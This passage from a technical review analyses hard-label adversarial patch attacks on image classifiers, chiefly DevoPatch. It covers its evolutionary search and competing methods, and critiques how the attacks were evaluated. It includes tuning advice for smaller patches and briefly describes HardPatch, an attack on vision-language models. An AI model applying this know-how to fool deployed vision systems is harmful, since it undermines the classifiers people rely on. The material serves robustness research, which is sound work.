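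### Newer starting points for whole-image attacks

Much recent work on hard-label attacks still focuses on the search after the starting point is chosen. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, for example, adds momentum to the search for a good direction away from the source image. Three papers from 2024 to 2026 instead look for a better starting point.

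*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) starts an untargeted attack from a fractal, a pattern generated by a simple formula, instead of random noise. The starting picture combines the low frequencies of the source image, which hold broad areas of light and colour, with the high frequencies of the fractal, which hold edges and fine texture. If the label doesn't change, the attack lowers the cutoff between low and high frequencies so that less of the source image remains, and tries again.

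Tajima and Ono reason that convolutional networks respond strongly to fine detail, so adding a fractal's edges to a blurred source image should change the label while keeping the image close to the original. A fractal also needs no training data or knowledge of the subject. During the search, they use the same operation to escape a local minimum. They report smaller changes than earlier methods on images that were difficult for those methods. The paper is inconsistent about the starting image, since its main algorithm lists uniform random noise while a separate one describes the fractal.

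For targeted attacks, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, start from a photograph of the target class but don't blend it evenly. Their method, TEA, finds the edges in the target image $x_t$ with a standard filter and blurs them into a soft map $E$, with values near 1 on edges and near 0 in smooth areas. Starting from $x_0 = x_t$, it repeats

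$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,(x - x_k)\cdot(1-E)$$

where $x$ is the source image and $\alpha$ is the step size. Smooth areas move quickly towards the source image and the edges mostly stay, on the assumption that edges are what keep the target label in place. When this stalls, TEA does the same in small regions of the picture. Swaminathan and Akgün call these regions patches, but the change still covers the whole image.

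On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and four models, TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance to the source image by 60%, while the next-best method, AHA, needed 845. The advantage shrinks with more queries. TEA stops making progress after roughly 550 to 600 queries, so Swaminathan and Akgün then switch to an existing attack, CGBA-H. On ResNet-50, the combination reached a median distance of 41.1 after 1,000 queries, compared with 52.1 for AHA. After 5,000 queries, both were at about 18.

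HopSkipJump was probably not working properly in these tests. Its median distance on ResNet-50 was still 79.6 after 20,000 queries, while its own paper reports 10.95 for a targeted attack on a ResNet-50. The image pairs differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In the table for small budgets, the columns for two other rivals also seem to swap places between rows. TEA has the lowest value in every row, so its early lead holds whichever way those columns are read.

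*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* presents DPAttack, an untargeted method that builds its starting direction from the source image alone. It cuts the image into small blocks, breaks each block into frequencies, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then generates noise with the same variation and keeps only whether the noise raises or lowers each pixel. The idea is that models tend to be sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Generating the direction takes no queries, but choosing the block size does.

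The paper compares this start with older ones on a ResNet-50 by measuring the distance from the source image at which the label changes. The mean distance was 28.9 for DPAttack's direction, 49.4 for Gaussian noise and 55.2 for a random picture of another class. So a picture of another class is a slightly worse start than noise for an untargeted whole-image attack, where any wrong label will do and the picture's content is of little use.

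### What could carry over to patches

This last result doesn't transfer directly, because a patch attack minimises the area changed rather than the distance from the source image. Blending a patch's pixels towards the source image, as TEA does, doesn't reduce that area unless some pixels become identical to the source. But the ideas behind the new starting points could still help.

For untargeted attacks, the rectangle could contain a fractal or DPAttack's frequency-shaped noise instead of a photograph. Chen and colleagues showed only that photographs work better than plain colours, and a pattern designed to disturb the network might work better than both. These patterns are unlikely to help in targeted attacks, since neither resembles the chosen class. HardBeat, a universal-patch method, starts from random patterns, but unlike DevoPatch, it changes them during the search.

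TEA's edge map has a more natural use in targeted attacks. If the target image's edges keep the model predicting the target class, an attacker could rank rectangles by how much of that edge detail they contain and test the highest-ranked first. The ranking would require no queries, but it would count edges in the background as much as edges on the object.

There seems to be no published test of these combinations. EvolBA, TEA and DPAttack are designed for changes to the whole image, and Chen and colleagues leave how to generate a stronger target image to future work. The simplest experiment would be to run DevoPatch on the same source image with many target pictures and report the best patch as well as the average. That would show how much a better starting picture could help before anyone designs a new way to produce one.

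## How does evolutionary search shrink the patch?

Once the attacker has a target image, they must find a small rectangle of it that still produces the wanted label. DevoPatch searches for this rectangle with differential evolution, an optimisation method from the 1990s that improves a set of candidate solutions, called the population, over many rounds. It makes each new candidate by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. It doesn't need a gradient, only a number to rank the candidates by.

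### Ranking rectangles by area

In DevoPatch, a candidate is a rectangle written as $v = (i_1, j_1, i_2, j_2)$, the row and column of its top-left corner followed by those of its bottom-right corner. Chen and colleagues rank the candidates by a fitness value, where lower is better:

$$g(x') = \begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_0 & \text{if } x' \text{ has the wanted label}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

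In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as wanted. The number of changed pixels, $\|x-x'\|_0$, is practically the area of the rectangle. (A pixel that happens to have the same colour in both pictures doesn't count.)

The search can still rank two rectangles that both keep the label, because it can compare their areas without the model.

### The first ten rectangles

By default, DevoPatch draws a population of ten candidate rectangles at random, each with its corners in margins along the edges of the image. The initialisation rate $\mu$ sets the width of the margins. Chen and colleagues use $\mu = 0.35$, which gives a margin of $\lfloor 224 \times 0.35 \rfloor = 78$ pixels on a 224 × 224 image. The top edge of a rectangle can then fall anywhere from row 0 to row 77, and the bottom edge from row 146 to row 223. The left and right edges have the same column ranges.

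On average, the top edge is at 38.5 and the bottom edge at 184.5, so the average height is 146 pixels. The average width is the same, and height and width are drawn independently, so the average area is $146^2 = 21{,}316$ pixels, about 42% of the image. The smallest possible rectangle measures 69 × 69 pixels, about 9.5% of the image, and the largest covers nearly all of it.

These figures describe the draws before any query. DevoPatch tests each rectangle and redraws it if the label is wrong, so the rectangles it keeps are probably larger on average. After twelve failures on the same candidate, it shrinks the margins to a single pixel, in effect using the whole target image, which is certain to have the wanted label.

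Every rectangle drawn with the full margins also covers the same central block of about 69 × 69 pixels. This seems a sensible starting point because photographs usually show their main object near the middle. Later rounds can move the patch elsewhere.

### One round of the search

In each round, DevoPatch takes the best candidate and two others chosen at random, $v_j$ and $v_q$, and computes

$$v_r = v_{\text{best}} + \gamma\,(v_j - v_q), \qquad v_m = v_r + \kappa, \qquad \kappa \in \{-1,0,1\}^4$$

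The mutation rate $\gamma$ is 1 by default. The noise $\kappa$ moves each coordinate by at most one pixel. Chen and colleagues call this second step "crossover", although in standard differential evolution that word means mixing the coordinates of two candidates. They avoid this because the second corner must lie below and to the right of the first. If a new rectangle breaks this rule or extends past the image border, DevoPatch corrects it.

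Suppose the best rectangle so far is (60, 70, 150, 160). Taking height and width as the differences between the corners, it measures 90 × 90 pixels and covers 8,100 pixels, or 16.1% of the image. The two random candidates are (40, 75, 165, 180), with 13,125 pixels, and (45, 72, 160, 190), with 13,570. Let the latter be the worst in the population. The mutation gives

$$(60,70,150,160) + (-5,\,3,\,5,\,-10) = (55,73,155,150)$$

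If the noise is (0, +1, −1, 0), the new candidate is (55, 74, 154, 150). It covers 99 × 76 = 7,524 pixels, or 15.0% of the image. DevoPatch pastes this part of the target image into the source image and sends the result to the model.

If the model returns the wanted label, the new candidate's fitness is 7,524. This is lower than the worst candidate's 13,570, so the new rectangle replaces that candidate. It is also lower than 8,100, so the next round starts from the new rectangle. If the model returns any other label, the fitness is infinite and the population doesn't change. The attacker has then used one query and learned only that this rectangle doesn't work.

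The new rectangle is taller than the old one but narrower. A search that only trimmed the edges could never make this exchange.

The rectangles in the population shrink because only the smaller ones survive. The mutation itself has no bias towards smaller rectangles, since the two random candidates are equally likely to appear in either order. With the order reversed and no noise, the mutation would produce (65, 67, 145, 170), which covers 8,240 pixels. This is slightly larger than the best rectangle, but it would still replace the worst if it kept the label.

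The steps also shrink as the candidates become more alike, because each step's size depends on how much the candidates differ. The first rectangles differ by tens of pixels, so the early steps are large. Late in the search, two candidates often differ by a single pixel. Chen and colleagues require $\gamma$ to be a whole number because half of that difference could round to zero.

As printed, the algorithm sends every new rectangle to the model, which wastes some queries. A rectangle at least as large as the worst one in the population won't be added even if the model's answer is favourable, barring the effect of the few pixels that the two pictures share. An attacker could compare the areas first and skip these queries.

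### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on each of three models. The query columns show the average number of queries the attack needed to reach its smallest patch.

| Model | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| ViT-B | 13.84% | 1,314 | 25.99% | 1,257 |
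| Mixer-B | 14.76% | 1,337 | 25.54% | 1,275 |

As a square, the average targeted patch on ResNet-152 would be about 109 pixels on a side, almost half the width of the picture.

The search is quick. Chen and colleagues needed 6.33 hours on one graphics card to send 10,000 queries for each of the 1,000 images, or about 440 queries per second. At that speed, 1,350 queries take about three seconds, though an online service would answer more slowly.

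Targeted attacks reach their final patch no later than untargeted ones, even though their patches are 1.7 to 2.4 times as large, depending on the model, and their budget is 50,000 queries instead of 10,000. The search seems to stop improving at about the same point for both, which suggests that the extra budget doesn't help.

### Why the default search stops early

Chen and colleagues interpret this as fast convergence and write that the search has found the best adversarial example after about 1,000 queries. But their own tests on ResNet-152 show that smaller patches exist. In the table, $p$ is the number of candidates in the population.

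| $p$ | $\mu$ | $\gamma$ | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 16.48% | 769 | 29.47% | 739 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 12.16% | 1,327 | 25.45% | 1,317 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.36% | 2,620 | 22.81% | 2,678 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 1 | 8.08% | 4,164 | 22.29% | 4,125 |
| 10 (default) | 0.35 | 1 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2 | 7.75% | 6,488 | 21.50% | 6,205 |
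| 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 6.91% | 7,083 | 21.22% | 6,909 |

With $\gamma = 4$, the average patch was 31% smaller in untargeted attacks and 11% smaller in targeted ones. The search took more than five times as many queries but stayed within the budget.

The update rule may explain why the default stops. With $\gamma = 1$, if no two candidates differ by more than one pixel in any coordinate, the difference and the noise together can move each coordinate by at most two pixels. The search can then reach only $5^4 = 625$ rectangles around the best one. If none of them is both smaller and successful, DevoPatch is stuck in a local minimum. It keeps no record of what it has tried, so in an untargeted attack it may spend the remaining 8,650 queries mostly on rectangles that have already failed.

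A larger $\gamma$ magnifies the same small differences. With $\gamma = 4$, a one-pixel difference becomes a jump of three to five pixels once the noise is added, and the number of reachable rectangles rises to $9^4 = 6{,}561$. Some of the accepted jumps also spread the population out again. However, early jumps often overshoot.

A larger population also delays the collapse, because it takes more successes to replace every candidate, and it may take fewer queries than setting $\gamma = 2$. Thirty candidates reached a patch area of 8.08% after 4,164 queries, while ten candidates with $\gamma = 2$ needed 6,488 to reach 7.75%. The thirty candidates also had the less favourable initialisation rate, $\mu = 0.10$. With ten candidates, raising $\mu$ to 0.35 reduced the area from 12.16% to 10.00% and added only about 20 queries. Thirty candidates with $\mu = 0.35$ might therefore do better than either,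 but Chen and colleagues don't report that combination.

They chose the default to keep the number of queries low, which is reasonable for an attacker who pays for each query or fears detection. An attacker who can make 10,000 queries should use other settings. The paper's discussion also describes its targeted results, about 25% of the image after about 1,300 queries, as a lower bound on the area an attack needs. The 25% can't be a lower bound, because the same attack reached 21.22% with $\gamma = 4$.

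The default row matches the main ImageNet results to the last digit, so they evidently tuned the attack's settings on the same images they later used to report its performance. This is a flaw, but it probably made little difference, because the untargeted area varied only from 9.99% to 10.25% between $\mu = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.40$.

### Does the search need this fitness and these operators?

The fitness function counts changed pixels, but it could instead measure how much their colours change. Chen and colleagues tried the sum of the absolute colour differences (the $\ell_1$ norm) and the Euclidean distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), and both produced larger patches. On ResNet-152, the patch area in untargeted attacks rose from 10.00% to 10.52% with $\ell_1$ and 11.21% with $\ell_2$. In targeted attacks, it rose from 23.78% to 24.64% with $\ell_1$ and 25.77% with $\ell_2$. Counting pixels also gave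 the smallest patches on the other two models, followed by $\ell_1$ and then $\ell_2$.

Their explanation is that a colour distance can give a large patch a good score if its colours match what it covers. Pasting blue sky over another blue sky, for example, changes the colours very little, so the search settles where the two pictures look alike. This is plausible, though the test favours the pixel count because it compares every version by area. If the attacker wanted the least visible patch instead of the smallest one, the Euclidean distance might be the better choice.

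Chen and colleagues also replaced DevoPatch's mutation and crossover with the standard versions, one at a time. Every version still succeeded on all images, but DevoPatch's own steps shrank the patches faster and to a smaller final size. Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give the final values.

That experiment compares two forms of differential evolution, so it doesn't show that a problem with only four unknowns needs an evolutionary search. An attacker could start with the whole target image and use binary search to find how far the top edge can move down before the label changes, then do the same for the other three edges. This would take about eight queries per edge, or about 32 in total. The result depends on which edge goes first, since moving it leaves less room to move the others, but trying all 24 orders would take only about 770 queries. The label might also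 disappear and return as an edge moves, in which case binary search could miss the furthest position that works. Even so, this would be a useful baseline, and the paper doesn't include one like it.

### Scattered pixels instead of a rectangle

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes SparseEvo, an earlier label-only search that also takes its colours from a picture of the target class, called the starting image. SparseEvo uses one bit for each pixel, where 1 means "take the colour from the starting image" and 0 means "keep the source image", so the changed pixels can lie anywhere. A candidate for a 224 × 224 image therefore has 50,176 bits, compared with about 29 for a DevoPatch rectangle.

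SparseEvo uses a binary substitute for ordinary differential evolution, which doesn't work on these bit strings because adding the difference of two bits to a third can give −1 or 2. It picks two candidates and builds a mixed string, taking each bit from one or the other with equal probability. It then keeps only the changed pixels that appear in both the best candidate and the mixed string. Finally, it restores a random fraction of the remaining changed pixels to their original colours. Fitness is the Euclidean distance from the source image, or infinity if the label is wrong.

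Under these rules, a new candidate never contains a changed pixel that the best candidate lacks. If it keeps the label, it must be closer to the source image than every other candidate, so it becomes the new best and replaces the worst. Once this has happened as many times as there are candidates, the population consists entirely of candidates that were the best when they were added, each containing all the changed pixels of the next. Mixing two of them and comparing the result with the current best then returns the current best. After that, SparseEvo makes progress only by restoring random pixels, and it can't change a restored pixel again. DevoPatch doesn't have this restriction, as the worked example showed when the rectangle grew taller.

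SparseEvo nevertheless changes far fewer pixels. In one example from Vo and colleagues, changing 78 pixels, or 0.16% of the image, was enough to make the model classify a traffic light as a "street sign". Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, re-tested SparseEvo against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images per task. It changed a median of 0.23% of the pixels after 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks and 0.70% after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks.

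DevoPatch's targeted average of 23.78% is about 34 times that last figure. The two results come from different models, images and query counts, and one is a median while the other is a mean, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. SparseEvo can choose the most useful pixels from anywhere in the picture, while a rectangle must include every pixel within its edges. Much of the gap therefore comes from requiring a connected region, which an attacker needs to print the patch as a single sticker.

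SparseEvo's encoding, a map of ones and zeros, can describe a rectangle, but restoring random pixels would fill the rectangle with holes in the first round. Chen and colleagues reject the encoding for a stronger reason, that it "cannot define contiguous regions", which isn't strictly true. DevoPatch uses four numbers that always describe a rectangle, however the search changes them.

RLGPA, the newer method, removes changed pixels in groups. It restores one group at a time to the original colours and reverses the step if the attack then fails. After at most 32 tests, it regroups the pixels that remain changed. A small neural network forms and orders the groups based on what has worked so far. With the full budgets, RLGPA lowered the median from SparseEvo's 0.23% to 0.04% in untargeted attacks and from 0.70% to 0.34% in targeted ones.

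Whether RLGPA beat SparseEvo depended on the query budget. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10's small images, SparseEvo had changed at most 5% of the image in 90% of cases after 1,000 queries, compared with 24% for RLGPA. After 2,000 queries, RLGPA led by 99% to 95%.

The learning also contributed less than the title suggests. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the trained network ended with a median of 24.5 changed colour values, compared with 25.5 for a fixed rule that always tried the groups with the best record first. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference. Regrouping mattered much more, since the median rose to 128 without it. DevoPatch might benefit from a similar record of failed rectangles, which wouldn't require a neural network.

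### Searching for the noise itself

DACES, a label-only attack from *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026), searches for noise over the whole image instead of borrowing colours from another picture. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, too many to search directly, so DACES evolves a much smaller grid of noise and enlarges it to full size.

The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which describes promising solutions with a bell-shaped probability distribution rather than combining individual candidates. It draws a set of candidates from this distribution, usually 23 in DACES, ranks them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better half. To limit computation, DACES adjusts the spread of each noise value separately and ignores correlations between the values.

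DACES uses a fitness function similar to DevoPatch's, the Euclidean distance from the source image plus a very large penalty if the label hasn't changed. It starts at the unmodified image, where every candidate has the true label and so gets the same penalty. It therefore widens the distribution each round until at least one candidate has a wrong label, then starts the normal optimisation.

A population of 23 would normally need 23 queries per round. DACES uses fewer by first sorting the candidates by distance, which needs no queries. While the population is still far from the decision boundary, it checks only the closest candidate and assumes that the others have a wrong label too. After the closest one has crossed back to the true label, it checks about six candidates, and once three quarters of those have crossed, it checks all 23. Duwe and colleagues report that this allows 80% more rounds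 with the same number of queries.

DACES had the lowest average score of five attacks compared on seven ImageNet models. The score adds up the size of the noise over 30,000 queries, so lower is better. DACES averaged about 146,000, and the next best, HopSkipJump, about 186,000. A simpler version of CMA-ES that produces only one new candidate per round averaged about 255,000. DACES differs from that version in other ways too, but the result is consistent with DevoPatch's own tests, in which larger populations found smaller changes.

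DACES was also fast, taking 25 seconds per ImageNet image. CGBA, the next fastest of the attacks that ran on a graphics card, took 75 seconds. DACES was no longer the strongest attack on CIFAR-100's smaller images, where its average score of about 40,800 was worse than HopSkipJump's 36,100 and CGBA's 32,000.

These results don't show how well CMA-ES would shrink a patch, because DACES only makes untargeted attacks and changes almost every pixel. But a patch would be a much easier problem for the algorithm, because four coordinates have only ten variances and covariances. CMA-ES could then learn, for instance, that the top and bottom edges should move together. It would have to round its candidates to whole pixels, which can stall the search in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

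### Are transformers harder to attack?

Chen and colleagues conclude that ViT-B and Mixer-B are more robust than ResNet-152, because DevoPatch needs larger patches to fool them. They suggest that both models limit the influence of any one region by cutting the input into separate tiles.

Untargeted attacks on ViT-B needed 38% more patch area than those on ResNet-152, and attacks on Mixer-B needed 48% more. In targeted attacks, the differences were only 9% and 7%. When the target images came from the internet, the average areas for targeted attacks on ResNet-152 and Mixer-B were almost equal.

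With one model of each type, it is also hard to say whether the tiles are responsible, because the models may differ in training data, accuracy and size. A better test would be to train the same transformer with different tile sizes and measure how the patch area changes.

Tests of SparseEvo, another label-only attack, are a further reason for caution, because two studies found opposite results about which type of model resists it better. Vo and colleagues found that a vision transformer resisted untargeted SparseEvo attacks better than a ResNet-50. But when Zhou and colleagues re-tested the attack, after 5,000 queries it had fooled the transformer on 93% of images by changing at most 0.5% of the pixels, compared with only 72% for the ResNet-50.

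Duwe and colleagues found a similar reversal. DACES needed about twice as much accumulated noise for the transformer as for the ResNet-50, while CGBA needed less than a third as much for the transformer as for the ResNet-50. An attack's result depends on both how robust the model is and how well the search suits it. DevoPatch's patches may therefore be larger on ViT-B because its search more often misses smaller ones that would work. Running DevoPatch on all three models with $\gamma = 4$ would help check this, but Chen and colleagues tested the higher mutation rates only on ResNet-152.

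### Newer patch attacks

No paper from 2024 to 2026 appears to re-test DevoPatch or report smaller label-only patches on the same ImageNet task. Newer patch attacks address other problems. *STROKE* (2026) covers small parts of the image with sparse occlusions and uses the model's scores. Its baselines are Patch-RS, TPA and IMPACT, a newer score-based attack that builds an irregular patch from several pieces. PatchBandit, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, also uses scores.

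*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) also uses differential evolution. It evolves the pixel changes themselves instead of cutting a patch from a photograph, and it attacks models that process both images and text.

HardPatch, which Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, is the closest to DevoPatch in terms of access. It uses only the text that a vision-language model returns, and it fills the most sensitive tiles of the image with noise that it refines using estimated gradients. A text answer can change gradually in meaning, which gives the search more guidance than a class label does, so HardPatch's results don't indicate how DevoPatch would compare. DevoPatch's ImageNet figures still come only from experiments by Chen and colleagues.

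## How should patch area, success and queries be compared?

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, DevoPatch succeeded on 100% of images, with an average patch area of 10.00% and 1,350 queries on average. Each of these numbers means little without the other two, and papers on other attacks often measure them by different rules.

### A success rate needs a limit on area

DevoPatch's 100% success rate follows from its design, because the attack can always fall back on practically the whole target image, even if its search finds nothing better. An attacker could match that rate with one query per image by replacing each source image with the target image, but the average patch area would then be 100%.

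The average area is more informative, but it can also be misleading. Suppose an attack on three images ends with patches covering 4%, 6% and 20% of the image. Its success rate is 100% and its average patch area is 10%. If a patch may cover at most 10% of the image, only two of the attacks succeed. The success rate then falls to 67%, and the average area, which counts only successful attacks, falls to 5%, even though the patches are the same.

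*Back in Black*, which covers attacks on whole images, has a strictest definition of success that requires the predicted label to be wrong, the attack to stay within its query budget, and the change to the image to stay within a size limit. The equivalent limit for a patch is a cap on its area, which DevoPatch's 100% success rate doesn't require.

### Were the other attacks on equal terms?

Chen and colleagues let DevoPatch, HPA and MPA choose the size of each patch, but they fixed the size for TPA, Adv-watermark and Patch-RS. Each fixed area matches the smallest square with whole-pixel sides that is at least as large as DevoPatch's average patch, so these three attacks get slightly more area than that average. The table gives the side lengths of these squares, calculated from the published areas.

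| Model and task | DevoPatch's average area | Fixed area | Side of square | TPA success | Patch-RS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, untargeted | 10.00% | 10.05% | 71 pixels | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B, untargeted | 13.84% | 14.06% | 84 pixels | 82.3% | 42.1% |
| Mixer-B, untargeted | 14.76% | 15.08% | 87 pixels | 96.1% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152, targeted | 23.78% | 24.12% | 110 pixels | 82.0% | 0.1% |
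| ViT-B, targeted | 25.99% | 26.36% | 115 pixels | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| Mixer-B, targeted | 25.54% | 25.90% | 114 pixels | 91.0% | 0.5% |

This comparison favors DevoPatch because it can use a smaller patch on easy images and a larger one on hard images, while TPA and Patch-RS must use the same area every time. Their measured area stays the same even when a smaller patch would have worked, and they fail on some hard images where DevoPatch would use a larger patch.

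A fair comparison would count how many of DevoPatch's own patches were no larger than 10.05%. Chen and colleagues don't give that number, and an average of 10.00% is mathematically possible with anywhere from about 0.5% to 100% of the patches meeting the cap.

The gap matters most for TPA. Chen and colleagues write that DevoPatch beats TPA in targeted attacks by 18.0, 28.2 and 9.0 percentage points on the three models. But DevoPatch's success rate is always 100%, so these figures are just TPA's failure rates. Under a common cap on patch area, TPA might have the higher success rate. Suppose DevoPatch's targeted patch areas on ResNet-152 follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, with a standard deviation of 19 points, the rough estimate from the repeated draws of target images. About 65% of the patches would then cover no more than 24.12% of the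 image, compared with TPA's success rate of 82.0%. The real distribution could be quite different, but nothing published rules this out.

Even then, TPA wouldn't be better in every respect, because it needs textures made from the model's training data. The conclusion about Patch-RS in targeted attacks is much safer, because its success rate is only 0.1% and DevoPatch would almost certainly beat that under the same cap.

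MPA is a better comparison for area, since it also chooses the size of its patches. On ResNet-152, its untargeted attacks needed an average patch area of 14.10%, clearly more than DevoPatch. On ViT-B, MPA needed 14.32% and DevoPatch 13.84%, although MPA failed on 1.8% of images. MPA's plain coloured rectangles therefore did nearly as well on that model as DevoPatch's pieces of photographs.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, reports that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information or access, which can make the older attacks look weaker than they are. When Suya and colleagues gave one such older attack surrogate models, the newer attack was no longer better. DevoPatch's comparison with Patch-RS has the same weakness, because only DevoPatch starts from a photograph of the target class.

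### Which queries count?

Chen and colleagues also write that DevoPatch needs one-seventh as many queries as MPA in untargeted attacks, but they count the two methods' queries differently. They count all 10,000 queries for MPA because it uses its whole budget and then picks the best result. DevoPatch also runs for its full budget and returns the best rectangle it found, but they count its queries only up to the one that produced its smallest patch.

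An attacker can't recognise that query when it happens, because a smaller patch might turn up later. The published average of 1,350 queries therefore assumes an attacker who knows exactly when to stop. Over 1,000 images, that average amounts to about 1.35 million queries, while the algorithm as printed sends at least 10 million. For targeted attacks, the corresponding figures are about 1.26 million and at least 50 million.

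A real attacker would use more than 1,350 queries on average, because they would need a stopping rule, such as giving up after 1,000 queries without improvement. That rule would raise the average to roughly 2,350, or less if it ended some searches too early and left larger patches. This is still a modest number of queries, so DevoPatch may well be efficient.

The counting rule also makes a search that gets stuck early appear to need few queries. Raising DevoPatch's mutation rate from 1 to 4 increased its published count from 1,350 queries to 7,083, even though both searches ran for the same 10,000 queries and the higher rate gave smaller patches. An attacker who intends to use the whole budget can therefore choose the higher rate without using more queries.

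Attacks with fixed areas, by contrast, can stop at the first success, but a failed attack appears to count as the entire query budget. Chen and colleagues say they follow the counting method of *Sparse-RS*, which averages over all images, including failures. The published figures fit this reading. In targeted attacks on ResNet-152, Patch-RS succeeded on one image out of 1,000 and averaged 49,950.3 queries. If the 999 failures used 50,000 queries each, the one success used about 300.

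The same assumption gives an estimate of what a successful untargeted attack cost. For Patch-RS, 44.6% of attacks failed and the average was 4,754 queries, so the average for the successful ones was

$$\frac{4{,}754 - 0.446 \times 10{,}000}{0.554} \approx 530$$

The last column of the table comes from this calculation, not from Chen and colleagues.

| Attack on ResNet-152, untargeted | Success rate | Published average | Average for successes |
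|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 4,754 | about 530 |
| Adv-watermark | 44.7% | 5,913 | about 860 |
| TPA | 84.8% | 2,768 | at least 1,470 |
| DevoPatch | 100% | 1,350 | 1,350 |

The figure for TPA is a minimum because TPA can stop early when its reward no longer changes. If its failed attacks used less than the full query budget, its successful ones must have used more queries than this figure.

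These numbers don't show that Patch-RS is faster than DevoPatch. Its figure of 530 queries covers only the 55.4% of images it attacked successfully, which are probably the easier ones. Patch-RS also stops as soon as its fixed-size patch works, while DevoPatch keeps shrinking a patch that already works, so DevoPatch may have got below 10.05% on those same images well before its last improvement. A fair comparison would count the queries each needed to find its first working patch of at most 10.05%.

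Failed attacks distort the median less than the mean, but once more than half of the attacks fail, the median equals the query budget and is no longer informative. In the *Sparse-RS* experiments, where the attacker sees scores, Patch-RS made untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with a mean of 2,808 queries and a median of 438. The mean is so much higher largely because 20.5% of the attacks failed, and each failure counted as 10,000 queries. The choice between mean and median can also reverse a ranking. In targeted attacks on the same model by two other versions of the attack, Sparse-RS + SH had a lower mean than Sparse-RS + SA (31,250 queries against 32,290) but a higher median (50,000 against 40,122).

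Attackers can also reduce the number of queries by covering more of the image. Yang and colleagues tested TPA with squares of three sizes in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using real scores. With 2% squares, the attack covered 7.80% of the image on average and needed 15,728 queries. With 4% squares, it covered 9.97% and needed 8,643 queries, and with 10% squares, it covered 15.36% and needed 3,747. The success rate was between 97.6% and 100% for all three sizes.

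### Does DevoPatch match a white-box attack?

Chen and colleagues compare DevoPatch with GAP, their name for the white-box patch of Brown and colleagues. They give GAP the rectangle that DevoPatch found for each image and the same number of queries, and GAP uses gradients to optimise the colours inside it. Both attacks succeed on every image against the model they attack, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their success rates are equivalent.

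The test is too easy to show that the two attacks are equally strong. DevoPatch already succeeds in every one of these rectangles, so GAP can at best match it. Testing both attacks in smaller rectangles would be more informative. DevoPatch would often fail after a small reduction in size, since it had already searched for a smaller patch and not found one. GAP would probably still succeed in some rectangles that are too small for DevoPatch, because it can choose any colours.

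Results at smaller areas support this. *Sparse-RS* includes a white-box attack called LOAP, which uses gradients to optimise the patch and searches for its location. With patches of 40 × 40 pixels, or 3.2% of the image, LOAP reached the target class on 94.8% of images for a ResNet-50, compared with 55.6% for Patch-RS, which uses the model's scores. DevoPatch's average targeted patch on ResNet-152 was about 7.5 times as large as LOAP's. In untargeted attacks on the ResNet-50 with 20 × 20 patches, the success rates were close, at 82.2% for LOAP and 79.5% for Patch-RS. Knowing the gradients therefore helps most when the patch is small and the attacker needs a particular class.

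Chen and colleagues also tried each patch on the two models for which it wasn't made. The table gives the success rates.

| Made on | Tested on | Untargeted, GAP | Untargeted, DevoPatch | Targeted, GAP | Targeted, DevoPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ViT-B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Mixer-B | 9.3% | 10.3% | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| ViT-B | ResNet-152 | 19.6% | 24.7% | 0% | 18.2% |
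| ViT-B | Mixer-B | 15.5% | 15.8% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Mixer-B | ResNet-152 | 21.6% | 30.5% | 0% | 20.3% |
| Mixer-B | ViT-B | 11.0% | 15.7% | 0% | 15.5% |

DevoPatch is ahead in every row, but the untargeted differences are mostly small. From ViT-B to Mixer-B, the gap is 0.3 points, or three images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Both attacks also cover the same part of the picture, which alone may change the label on some images.

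Patch area also affects comparisons between models. Chen and colleagues point out that patches made on ViT-B and Mixer-B transfer to ResNet-152 better than patches made on ResNet-152 transfer to those two models. The ViT-B and Mixer-B patches were also larger, averaging 13.84% and 14.76% in untargeted attacks, compared with 10.00% for ResNet-152, so size may explain some of the difference in transfer.

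DevoPatch's own results also support this. Its patches made on ResNet-152 caused ViT-B to predict the chosen class on 10.4% of images in the targeted test, but any wrong class on only 7.5% in the untargeted test. Causing one particular class should be harder, but the targeted patches were more than twice as large and contained a larger piece of the target photograph.

The two attacks differ most in the targeted columns. This could be a strength of DevoPatch, because an attacker could use the patch on a model without querying it. Alternatively, the other models may have correctly recognised an object that Chen and colleagues pasted into the picture.

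### When is the new label wrong?

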